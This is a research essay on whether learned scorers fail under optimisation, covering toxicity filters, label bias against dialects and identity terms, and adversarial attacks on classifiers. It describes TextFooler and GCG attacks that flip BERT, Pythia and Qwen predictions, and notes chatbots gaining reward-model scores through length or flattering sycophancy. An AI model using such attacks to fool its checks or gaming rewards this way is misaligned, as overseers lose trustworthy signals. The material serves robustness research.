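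For sampling, Welbl and colleagues used a different scorer, so that Perspective would not both choose and grade the outputs. They took BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, and trained it further on a public set of labelled comments. The program generated up to four outputs and stopped as soon as one had a BERT toxicity score below 0.01. If none did, it kept the one with the lowest score. For the training filter, however, they used Perspective both to select the documents and to grade the results.

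The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that Pozzobon and colleagues later rescored. The generator wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens each for every fragment, and the table gives the share of fragments for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Version of the generator | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
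| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Best of up to four outputs | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Filtered at 0.05, best of up to four | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Choosing among four outputs lowered toxicity scores more than discarding 78% of the training documents did, and took a tiny fraction of the compute. The combined methods beat the best published results by a factor of six on toxic prompts and seventeen on the others. But those published results came from a 2020 paper, and Pozzobon and colleagues have shown that Perspective's scores from different years aren't directly comparable. The reductions within the table are a safer guide, and they are also larger.

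### What people thought of the outputs

A score this low could mean that the generator had become harmless or that Perspective could no longer detect the harm. To find out, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations from each version of the generator, this time up to 100 tokens long. High-scoring outputs had become rare, so they included extra ones and corrected for this in the averages. Each continuation went to at least three of 49 raters, who judged whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt. Agreement between raters was 0.49 for the unmodified generator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only fair agreement, but it is typical for judgements of toxicity. Raters were unsure how to judge sarcasm, for example, or neutral reports of violence.

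On average, stronger interventions made the outputs less toxic according to both human raters and Perspective. The raters also found the text about as readable as before, judging 97% or 98% of it comprehensible in every version. This result slightly favours PPLM, because Welbl and colleagues removed its most repetitive outputs before the rating.

Among outputs that still scored above 0.75, however, the average human rating dropped to near zero as the interventions got stronger, while the average Perspective score stayed at around 0.85, according to Welbl and colleagues' summary of the study. After strong intervention, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as very toxic were false alarms. A description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90. An advertisement for a music app called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, presumably because of the app's name.

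Words for minority groups were common among the high-scoring outputs. After training on the most heavily filtered data, the generator used the word "gay" in 30.2% of its outputs that scored above 0.5, compared with 4.1% for the unmodified generator. One of the researchers read 50 of the outputs and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% to be toxic and the rest unclear.

This can be read as an example of Goodhart's law, in which Perspective worked well until a text generator was optimised against it, and its high scores then stopped indicating toxicity.

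### Why false alarms would rise anyway

A more ordinary explanation applies to any imperfect test. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and these rates never change. Suppose it is then run on two sets of 10,000 texts, one in which 10% are toxic and one in which 0.5% are.

| | 10% toxic | 0.5% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 900 | 45 |
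| Harmless texts flagged | 90 | 99.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 31% |

The scorer is equally accurate in both cases, but most of its alarms in the second are false because so little toxic text is left. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

Welbl and colleagues' interventions made toxic text rare, as intended. The share of flagged texts that were false alarms was therefore likely to rise whether or not the optimisation had damaged the scorer, so the rise is little evidence of damage (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Showing damage would require evidence that the scorer now flags a larger share of harmless texts, or misses a larger share of toxic ones, than before. The published figures don't separate these rates.

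The rise of "gay" from 4.1% to 30.2% of high-scoring outputs may have the same explanation, since a word's share can grow simply because other high-scoring outputs have disappeared. In the tests with longer continuations, the chance of getting at least one score above 0.5 in 25 attempts fell from 0.86 to 0.24 for toxic prompts and from 0.37 to 0.04 for non-toxic ones. If the attempts were independent, the share of single outputs above 0.5 fell by a factor of about 7 for toxic prompts and 11 for non-toxic ones. The share of high-scoring outputs containing "gay" rose by a factor of about 7, so the number of such outputs containing the word may hardly have changed. This estimate is rough, because continuations of the same prompt are not independent. In the 20-token tests, the share of outputs above 0.5 fell only three- or fourfold, which would mean the number of high-scoring outputs containing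 "gay" roughly doubled.

Perspective was already biased before any optimisation. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unmodified generator's outputs, but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 for toxicity.

The false alarms also don't support the Goodhart reading. The generator was optimised for low scores, so exploiting the scorer's mistakes would mean producing toxic text that scored low, as a troll does by typing "idiiot". The false alarms are harmless text that still scored high despite the optimisation. If low-scoring toxic text had replaced the obvious kind, human ratings of toxicity would have stayed high while the scores fell, but the human ratings fell too.

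Welbl and colleagues also report how well each scorer's ranking of the outputs matched the human ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Perspective's figure fell from 0.49 with the unmodified generator to 0.30 with the most heavily filtered one, and to 0.17 when the BERT classifier was also used to select outputs. With all three methods combined it was 0.49 again, so the match did not steadily worsen as more optimisation was applied. When the BERT classifier was used to select outputs from the otherwise unmodified generator, its own match with human ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.62, while Perspective's fell to 0.35, although Perspective was not used in the selection. If optimising against a scorer damaged that scorer in particular, the BERT classifier's match should have fallen more than Perspective's. With 300 outputs per version, differences of about 0.1 may be chance.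 The figures for all three methods combined are especially uncertain, because only three of those outputs scored 0.75 or more.

The base-rate calculation does show a problem for developers. Removing flagged text mostly removes toxic text when 91% of alarms are right, but mostly removes harmless text when only 31% are. At that point, lowering the score further does little good and may do harm. Welbl and colleagues conclude much the same, that people may not find the outputs any less toxic when Perspective's score falls further. That conclusion holds even if the scorer is no worse than it was at the start.

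This experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that a learned score breaks under optimisation. The pressure was mild, and people found the text less toxic, as the researchers intended. A much harder search might have found the low-scoring insults that this one didn't.

### What the filtered generator lost

Base rates can't explain the damage that filtering did to the generator itself, because measuring that damage doesn't involve any alarms. Welbl and colleagues compared the generator's loss on the same texts with and without filtering. The loss is lower the better the generator predicts each next token of a text that somebody else wrote.

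The strictest filter reduced the 1.4-billion-parameter generator's ability to predict web text to about that of an unfiltered generator with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a long passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss rose by 7% on the documents Perspective rated least toxic and by 34% on those it rated most toxic. Some of this increase is intended, since a generator that predicts abuse badly is less likely to write it.

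A generator trained on filtered text may also become worse at recognising abuse. The PPLM classifier, which reads the generator's internal states, had an F1 score of 0.78 on the unmodified generator and 0.73 on the most heavily filtered one. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding toxic text instead. They trained billion-parameter generators on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. When 4chan made up 10% of the data, the generator was more toxic at first but much easier to steer. On prompts about minority groups, its toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 49.5 without steering and 16.3 with weak steering, compared with 41.4 and 36.3 for the generator trained on C4 alone. Strong steering reduced the score to 2.6 but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a large drop in general ability. Li and colleagues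 measured toxicity only with Perspective, so some of the fall from 16.3 to 2.6 could be an improvement that no reader would notice.

Filtering worsened the predictions of Welbl and colleagues' generator more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, it predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, both losses rose, but the loss for female actors rose more. Among sentences about four ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their loss increased the most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, even though the generator was already worse at predicting African-American English.

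These measurements probably understate the problem when the filter acts on outputs. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter with a minimum acceptance rate of ε can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) / n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about actresses. For a text of 100 tokens, it can raise the loss per token by at most 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18. The loss can therefore rise only slightly even when a generator has practically stopped mentioning a whole group of people.

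In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with a different generator and mostly different methods. They tested four techniques on GPT-2: PPLM, further training on harmless text, combining GPT-2's predictions with those of a second model trained on harmless text, and keeping the least toxic of ten outputs. They measured perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss and is roughly the number of tokens among which the model's prediction is split. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

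Xu and colleagues also increased the strength of one method, GeDi, which uses the second model. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets in the two dialects were matched versions of each other, so a difference in subject matter can't account for the gap. This result fits the fragility argument better than anything in Welbl and colleagues' study, since a modest bias became enormous as the pressure increased. But perplexity measures how well the generator predicts text, and at such strengths it predicts almost all text badly.

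Crowdworkers also noticed the damage when they compared continuations from GPT-2 and its detoxified versions side by side, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified text less toxic but usually worse written. Quality fell further for prompts in African-American English, where the text from all four methods tended to go off topic. Welbl and colleagues' raters had noticed almost no loss of quality, perhaps because they judged each text by itself, which makes small differences harder to see.

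Perspective's scores were a poor guide to differences in toxicity between the dialects. Welbl and colleagues applied strict filtering and then prompted their generator with tweets. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-Aligned English. Human raters put average toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer relying on Perspective would have tried to fix a gap that human raters did not find, probably with more filtering, which had already made the generator worse at African-American English.

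In both studies, optimisation passed the scorer's mistakes on to the generator. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data, in which harmless texts that mention minorities or use African-American English are too often labelled toxic. This harm differs from overoptimisation because the generator did become less toxic, as the score was meant to ensure, but lost something the score had never measured. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom has the same structure, on a vastly larger scale.

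How much a filter harms particular groups depends a good deal on its classifier and threshold. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Perspective with a threshold of 0.8 removed almost equal shares of the mentions of Western and non-Western men and women. Two other toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more than twice as often as mentions of men. Very low thresholds may therefore explain much of the unequal losses in Welbl and colleagues' study.

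Newer filters still have this problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are language models that block harmful text while a chatbot is in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people at least about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. Many false alarms are to be expected here too, because most web text is harmless and the study deliberately used sentences on which the systems disagreed. The worst case came from a simple list of sexual words rather than a toxicity classifier. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 8.1%.

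## How much of the failure comes from the labels?

Xu and colleagues blamed the labelled data for the harm that detoxification did to African-American English. A critic of the fragility argument can go further and blame the data for most of the failures described so far. On this view, the scorers learned their labels accurately, but the labels were few, came from strangers working in a hurry, and covered a narrow range of text, so even a model that learned them perfectly would do badly on other kinds of text.

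Three different faults can produce the same bad score, and they need different cures.

| Fault | Example | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or contested labels | Raters mark a friendly greeting in an unfamiliar dialect as rude | Relabel with better instructions or better-informed raters; where people truly disagree, decide whose judgement counts |
| Missing kinds of text | The data contain many insults with the word "gay" and few ordinary sentences with it | Collect the missing text |
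| A shortcut in the model | Horror films get worse reviews, so the model marks down any review containing "horror" | Add texts on which the shortcut fails, or use a model less inclined to take it |

Text missing from the training data and shortcuts learned by the model overlap as causes of failure, because a shortcut survives training only if few training examples contradict it. To separate the two causes, researchers have to vary either the model or the data while holding the other fixed.

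### How researchers built the datasets

Abuse is about as rare on Twitter as on Wikipedia. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Researchers therefore search for abusive tweets, and how they search affects what a model can learn.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They collected 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users who had used these terms, then sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained one. At least three crowdworkers read each tweet. A majority of a tweet's readers called it hate speech in only 5% of cases, and all of them did in only 1.3%. Most of the other tweets were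 offensive but not hateful, and some were in the sample only because Hatebase listed words such as "bird" and "charlie".

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked the tweets in this collection against lists of slurs and swear words and found at least one such word in 24,563 of the 24,783. Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets had none, which is too few for a model to learn much about hate speech that doesn't use those words. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on these tweets missed almost 40% of the hate speech. It passed one tweet which said that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the US.

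Some of the labels were also wrong. Raters labelled one tweet as hate speech for a sexist insult about curiosity, perhaps because they took curiosity for a person. Another tweet with that label contained a slur, but its writer was complaining about a football team's racist name. Davidson and colleagues suspect that raters skimmed the tweets and reacted to single words, a shortcut people also criticize in the models.

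Wulczyn and colleagues built their Wikipedia collection without keyword searches, and the version that Gröndahl and colleagues used contained 13,590 attacks and 102,274 ordinary comments. Its labels were still noisy, since agreement between raters was 0.45, close to the 0.49 that Welbl and colleagues found among their own raters.

A classifier can learn to rely on keywords even when its training data wasn't collected by keyword search, because most online abuse contains abusive words. Wiegand and colleagues found a listed abusive word in 77% of the abusive comments in an extended version of the Wikipedia data. Yin and Zubiaga give counts for another collection, known as Founta, of 99,996 tweets that began as a random sample and was then supplemented to raise the share of abuse. By those counts, a program that flagged every tweet containing a listed slur or swear word and passed all others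 would agree with the human labels on 89% of the collection, if offensive and abusive tweets are counted together. A program that passed every tweet would agree on 68%. Training a model to match these labels will therefore move it a long way towards using a word list before learning anything else improves its accuracy.

### Football as a sign of sexism

Searching by keyword also makes harmless words look abusive. Two of the seven models that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked were trained on a collection of racist and sexist tweets that its creators found with 17 search terms. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how closely they were tied to the abusive label, "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were all in the top ten.

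They trained a simple classifier on this collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. When they removed 25 topic words like these from the data, the classifier's F1 score on its own collection fell from 80.5 to 74.7, so some of its original score had come from recognising the subject. A single user had also written 99% of the racist tweets in the collection, so a model could do well by learning that person's style.

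These flaws probably explain part of the drop that Gröndahl and colleagues saw when they moved models between collections. In Wiegand and colleagues' tests on the Founta tweets, a classifier trained on the tweets themselves scored 87.3, one trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8, and one trained on the football-heavy collection scored 60.9. The classifiers had the same design, so the difference must come from the data. But the two collections that transferred well also contained the most abuse with obviously abusive words, so classifiers trained on them may have learned to spot those words rather than to recognize abuse in general.

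### Adding the missing sentences

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested the effect of filling a known gap in a classifier's training data. They worked at Jigsaw, whose early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data contained 127,820 Wikipedia comments, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic ones but in only 0.5% overall. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" had a toxic label. Those labels may well have been right, since people do use the word as an insult, but the data had too few ordinary sentences containing it.

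Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, choosing them so that comments containing each affected word would be toxic no more often than comments in general. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They trained a control model with 4,620 random passages to check whether any extra text would help.

They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences such as "I hate all [group]" and "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", half of them toxic. For each identity word t, they measured how far the false-alarm rate on sentences with that word differed from the overall rate, and added up the differences:

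Σ |FPR − FPR_t|.

The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages and rose to 77.7 with the random ones. With only about 50 words, a sum this large must cover all ten training runs of each model, which makes the average difference about 15 percentage points before the repair and 10 after it.

Adding less than 4% more data removed nearly a third of the unevenness, and the comparison with random passages shows that the choice of text was responsible. The rest may have remained because encyclopedia articles contain few sentences that resemble "I am a gay man". On ordinary comments, the chance that the model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one was 0.960 before the addition and 0.959 after it, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the unevenness or its reduction.

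### When the raters are the problem

More training text wouldn't help if raters misjudged it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, and found that tweets in African American English were more often labelled "offensive" in the Hatebase collection (a correlation of 0.42). They then trained a neural network on the collection. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*,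 found bias in the same direction with all five Twitter collections they tried.

The false-alarm rates can't establish that the network made the raters' bias worse. If a larger share of one group's tweets carry the offensive label, even a model that predicts the labels as well as possible will usually raise more false alarms in that group. The network agreed with the labels more often on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). It could still have amplified the bias, and *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that models may learn and exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels.

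Sap and colleagues found better evidence against the labels by changing only the instructions given to crowdworkers. They used 1,351 tweets, and five people judged each tweet under each set of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 42.5% of judgements on tweets in African American English said the tweet could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. A scorer trained on one set of answers would therefore differ from a scorer trained on another.

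The lower figures may not be correct, since three quarters of the workers were white and some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. Ratings also vary with raters' views. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on that scale.

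Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't fix this. Suppose each rater's judgement is off by a shared bias b, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging n ratings reduces the noise to σ/√n, but the average is still off by b, however many raters there are. For contested cases, there may be no single right answer, and somebody has to choose whose reaction the score should predict.

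### Correcting the labels or correcting the model

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared both approaches in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and about 86,000 of the Founta tweets.

One way to discourage a shortcut is to train a crude second model on only the suspicious feature, such as a count of swear words, and combine its predictions with RoBERTa's during training. RoBERTa then gains little from learning the shortcut, because the crude model already captures it. Only RoBERTa remains in use after training. With swear words as the feature, this reduced the false alarm rate on harmless tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but the F1 score fell from 92.3 to 85.6. It is unclear how much of that drop reflects worse classification, because the raters who labelled the training data also labelled the test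 data, so a model that stops copying their mistakes scores lower.

Other methods discarded two thirds of the training data, for instance by keeping only the tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa to learn. These methods kept the F1 score up but did little to lower the false alarm rate on tweets with swearing, which stayed at 60% or more.

To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rewrite tweets from African American English into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewrite of a tweet labeled toxic to be harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 labels, and they agreed with 84% of the 50 changes they checked by hand. The table compares the results, including the share of tweets flagged in a separate collection from users who had stated their race.

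| Training method | False alarms, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Dialect made less rewarding | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| 954 labels changed | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Changing about 1% of the labels with a rough automatic method did more than any of the cleverer training methods. This is good evidence for the critic, but it is incomplete because the gap between white and African American authors shrank by only about a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 points. Careful relabelling by people who speak the dialect might narrow the gap further.

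No version of RoBERTa was good at recognising toxic sentences without offensive words, such as an insult about how French people smell. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022) found that Perspective also missed much of the misogyny in tweets to the actress Amber Heard when the tweets contained no swearing. But some of those tweets expressed distrust or took sides, which isn't necessarily toxic under Jigsaw's definition.

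### Reviews rewritten to reverse their sentiment

Film reviews provide a cleaner test because few people would dispute whether a review is favourable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 reviews while changing as little as possible. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The genre, the plot and most of the wording stayed the same, so a model that relied on them would misclassify the edited review.

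The table shows accuracy on the original reviews and then on the rewritten ones. Guessing would give 50%. The linear model adds up word weights, like the invented scorer that missed "idiiot". The LSTM is a small neural network that reads the words in order. ELMo supplies a similar network with pretrained representations of words, and BERT is a fully pretrained model.

| Training data | Linear model | LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
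|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The linear model's 51.0% accuracy on rewritten reviews is hard to attribute to wrong labels. The model had given negative weight to "horror" and positive weight to "romantic", which helped on ordinary reviews but not on rewritten ones. Training it on eleven times as many ordinary reviews raised its accuracy on rewritten ones by only 10 points, while adding 1,700 rewritten reviews to the training data raised it by 36.

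BERT was trained on the same 1,700 reviews with the same labels and scored 82.2. The labels were therefore good enough for a model to learn something much closer to sentiment, so the small models' failure was partly due to limitations of the models themselves. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from training on much more text, in which the accidental patterns of film reviews may not have held.

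Some of the improvement from training on rewritten reviews may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could classify reviews as original or rewritten with 77% accuracy. Reviews from other websites are a better check because no crowdworker had edited them. On those reviews, replacing half of the ordinary training reviews with rewritten ones raised the linear model's accuracy by 2 points on Amazon and 6 on Yelp, and BERT's by 5 and 4. These gains are far smaller than the 33-point difference the linear model showed on rewritten reviews.

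BERT's advantage also disappeared on a different task. Kaushik and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the original pairs had left clues in the second sentence, so a small network reading only that sentence got 69% right. When other workers rewrote the first sentence to change the answer, BERT's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 39.7%, not far above guessing. Even after training on 500,000 pairs with the same clues, 300 times as many as before, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 54.3%. Pretraining had protected BERT from other misleading patterns, but not from these.

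### The same flaws in preference labels

Reward models also depend on human judgements, which have their own biases. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the improvement from training chatbots on reward models came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views and sometimes chose a well-written answer endorsing a mistake over a correct one.

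These results are older, but the problem has persisted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36), so raters' tastes can't fully explain the model's bias. The researchers reduced the bias, but didn't eliminate it, by training models on extra pairs that isolated each feature, much as Kaushik and colleagues had done with reviews.

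Developers now use far more data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, was trained on 26 million preference pairs, over 200 times the number of comments in the Wikipedia collection. People checked only a smaller set, which language models used as a guide for curating the rest, so any bias in that set could spread through millions of labels. The amount of data doesn't clearly separate reward models from toxicity scorers, since Perspective's 2021 version had already been trained on 38 million labelled records.

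More pairs help with random disagreement and rare subjects, but not with a bias that the pairs share. Suppose raters' choices follow quality + c × length, with c slightly above zero. A larger dataset makes the estimate of c more accurate but doesn't make c smaller. A chatbot trained against the resulting score can then keep raising its score by writing longer responses, even after it can no longer improve their quality.

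Better labels are a stronger answer than more labels, and the critic is right that they would have prevented many of the failures on dialect and identity words. They would have done little about "idiiot" or deleted spaces, because raters already recognized those insults and the models had seen too few of them. Each successful repair also started with someone who already knew the fault. Dixon and colleagues had a list of identity words, Zhou and colleagues had a dialect in mind, and Kaushik and colleagues' editors knew which words expressed the sentiment. A program searching for high scores can find faults that nobody has listed.

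## Are larger, pretrained classifiers harder to fool?

Most of the scorers that missed misspelt insults were small models trained mainly on labelled comments. A sceptic of the fragility argument can object that such models could not represent what a sentence means, so they relied on individual words. In that case, their failures are evidence about the technology of 2017, but only weak evidence about a model with a thousand times as many parameters and a large share of the internet in its training data.

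Pretraining could make a classifier harder to fool. A model that learns to fill in missing words does better if it treats "awful" and "dreadful" alike, because they appear in the same places, and if it tracks which word a "not" applies to. When developers then fit this model to labelled reviews, it can score "dreadful" correctly even if no labelled review contains the word, which a scorer that adds up word weights can't do. Most pretrained models also break an unknown spelling into familiar pieces, so they can get some information from "idiiot".

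Pretraining gives a classifier a better representation of text, but the labels still determine how the classifier uses it. A pretrained model can learn from those labels to treat certain words as signs of toxicity, as RoBERTa did in Zhou and colleagues' test.

### Unfamiliar text and hostile text

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained thirteen models on one kind of text and tested them on another. For example, they trained models on professional critics' one-line film reviews and tested them on long reviews by the public, or trained them on reviews of one type of restaurant and tested them on reviews of another.

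The pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy on the unfamiliar text. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's performance fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. Size alone didn't explain the difference, since larger versions of BERT lost about as much as smaller ones. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data, did better than the large version of BERT. But the amount of data isn't a full explanation either, because some of the weaker models used word representations derived from 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

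Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether the models became less confident on text unlike their training data. A scorer that reliably became less confident on such text could give warning of extremal Goodhart, because its confidence would drop as a search moved away from the training data. The older models were often more confident about the unfamiliar text than about ordinary film reviews. The pretrained models' confidence always distinguished the two better than chance, but far from reliably.

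Pretrained models can lose their advantage even without an attacker. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than the older ones when some of the data was noisy.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used a program called TextFooler to create texts meant to cause errors, whereas nobody had picked the earlier unfamiliar texts for that purpose. TextFooler deletes each word of a review in turn to find which deletions change the classifier's prediction most. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 close synonyms, drops those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much according to a separate model, and keeps the one that most weakens the original prediction. It continues until the prediction flips or it runs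 out of words. One edit turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances".

The table gives the results for 1,000 film reviews with an average length of 215 words.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

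BERT was harder to fool. The program needed about twice as many queries and changed more words, but BERT still misclassified most of the reviews after they were edited. Some of the edits may have changed a review's sentiment, which would make BERT's new classification correct. When people labelled 100 edited sentences that the program had aimed at an LSTM, their labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time. An 8% mismatch is far too small to explain BERT's drop in accuracy, although nobody ran the same check on the reviews that fooled BERT.

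Jin and colleagues then gave each model the reviews that had fooled the others. BERT correctly classified 88% of those that had fooled the LSTM and 90% of those that had fooled the convolutional network. The pretrained model therefore avoided most of the smaller models' mistakes, but a new search found different ones. Replacing words at random was much less effective than searching. On a set of short reviews, BERT's accuracy was 11.5% when the program chose the words and 68.3% when the same share of words was replaced at random. Training BERT on the edited reviews raised its accuracy against the program only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

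### From 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

BERT and an LSTM differ in design, pretraining and size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) came much closer in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of language models that share a design and pretraining data, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a stronger family with far more pretraining data, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

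They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 labelled examples per task. Two tasks were ordinary: judging whether a film review is positive and whether an email is spam. Two were mechanical checks of whether two passwords match and whether one word is longer than another. The last two used people's preferences between chatbot answers, the same kind of data that reward models are trained on.

The attacks added a short string of nonsense to the text. The strongest, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens. It uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which single-token replacements would move the output furthest towards the wrong answer, tests the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Ten nonsense tokens after a film review don't change whether the reviewer liked the film, so this is an edit attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack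 turns into errors.

On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which fits the objection about size. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference to robustness on word length. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the trend on helpfulness was unclear.

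The small models' weakness at some tasks doesn't fully explain why size improves robustness on some and not others. It could account for the difference between film reviews, where Pythia's accuracy on unaltered text rose with size from 86.1% to 95.5%, and spam, where even the smallest model scored 98.0%. But accuracy on word length also rose, from 87.6% to 96.0%, without any gain in robustness. Howe and colleagues don't explain which tasks benefit, so nobody can safely predict from the film reviews how a large toxicity scorer would do.

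The 20% figure also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, because success rose smoothly with the computation used for the attack at every model size. Larger models took more computation to attack, partly because each attempt means running a larger model. In most cases, they also took more relative to the computation used to pretrain them.

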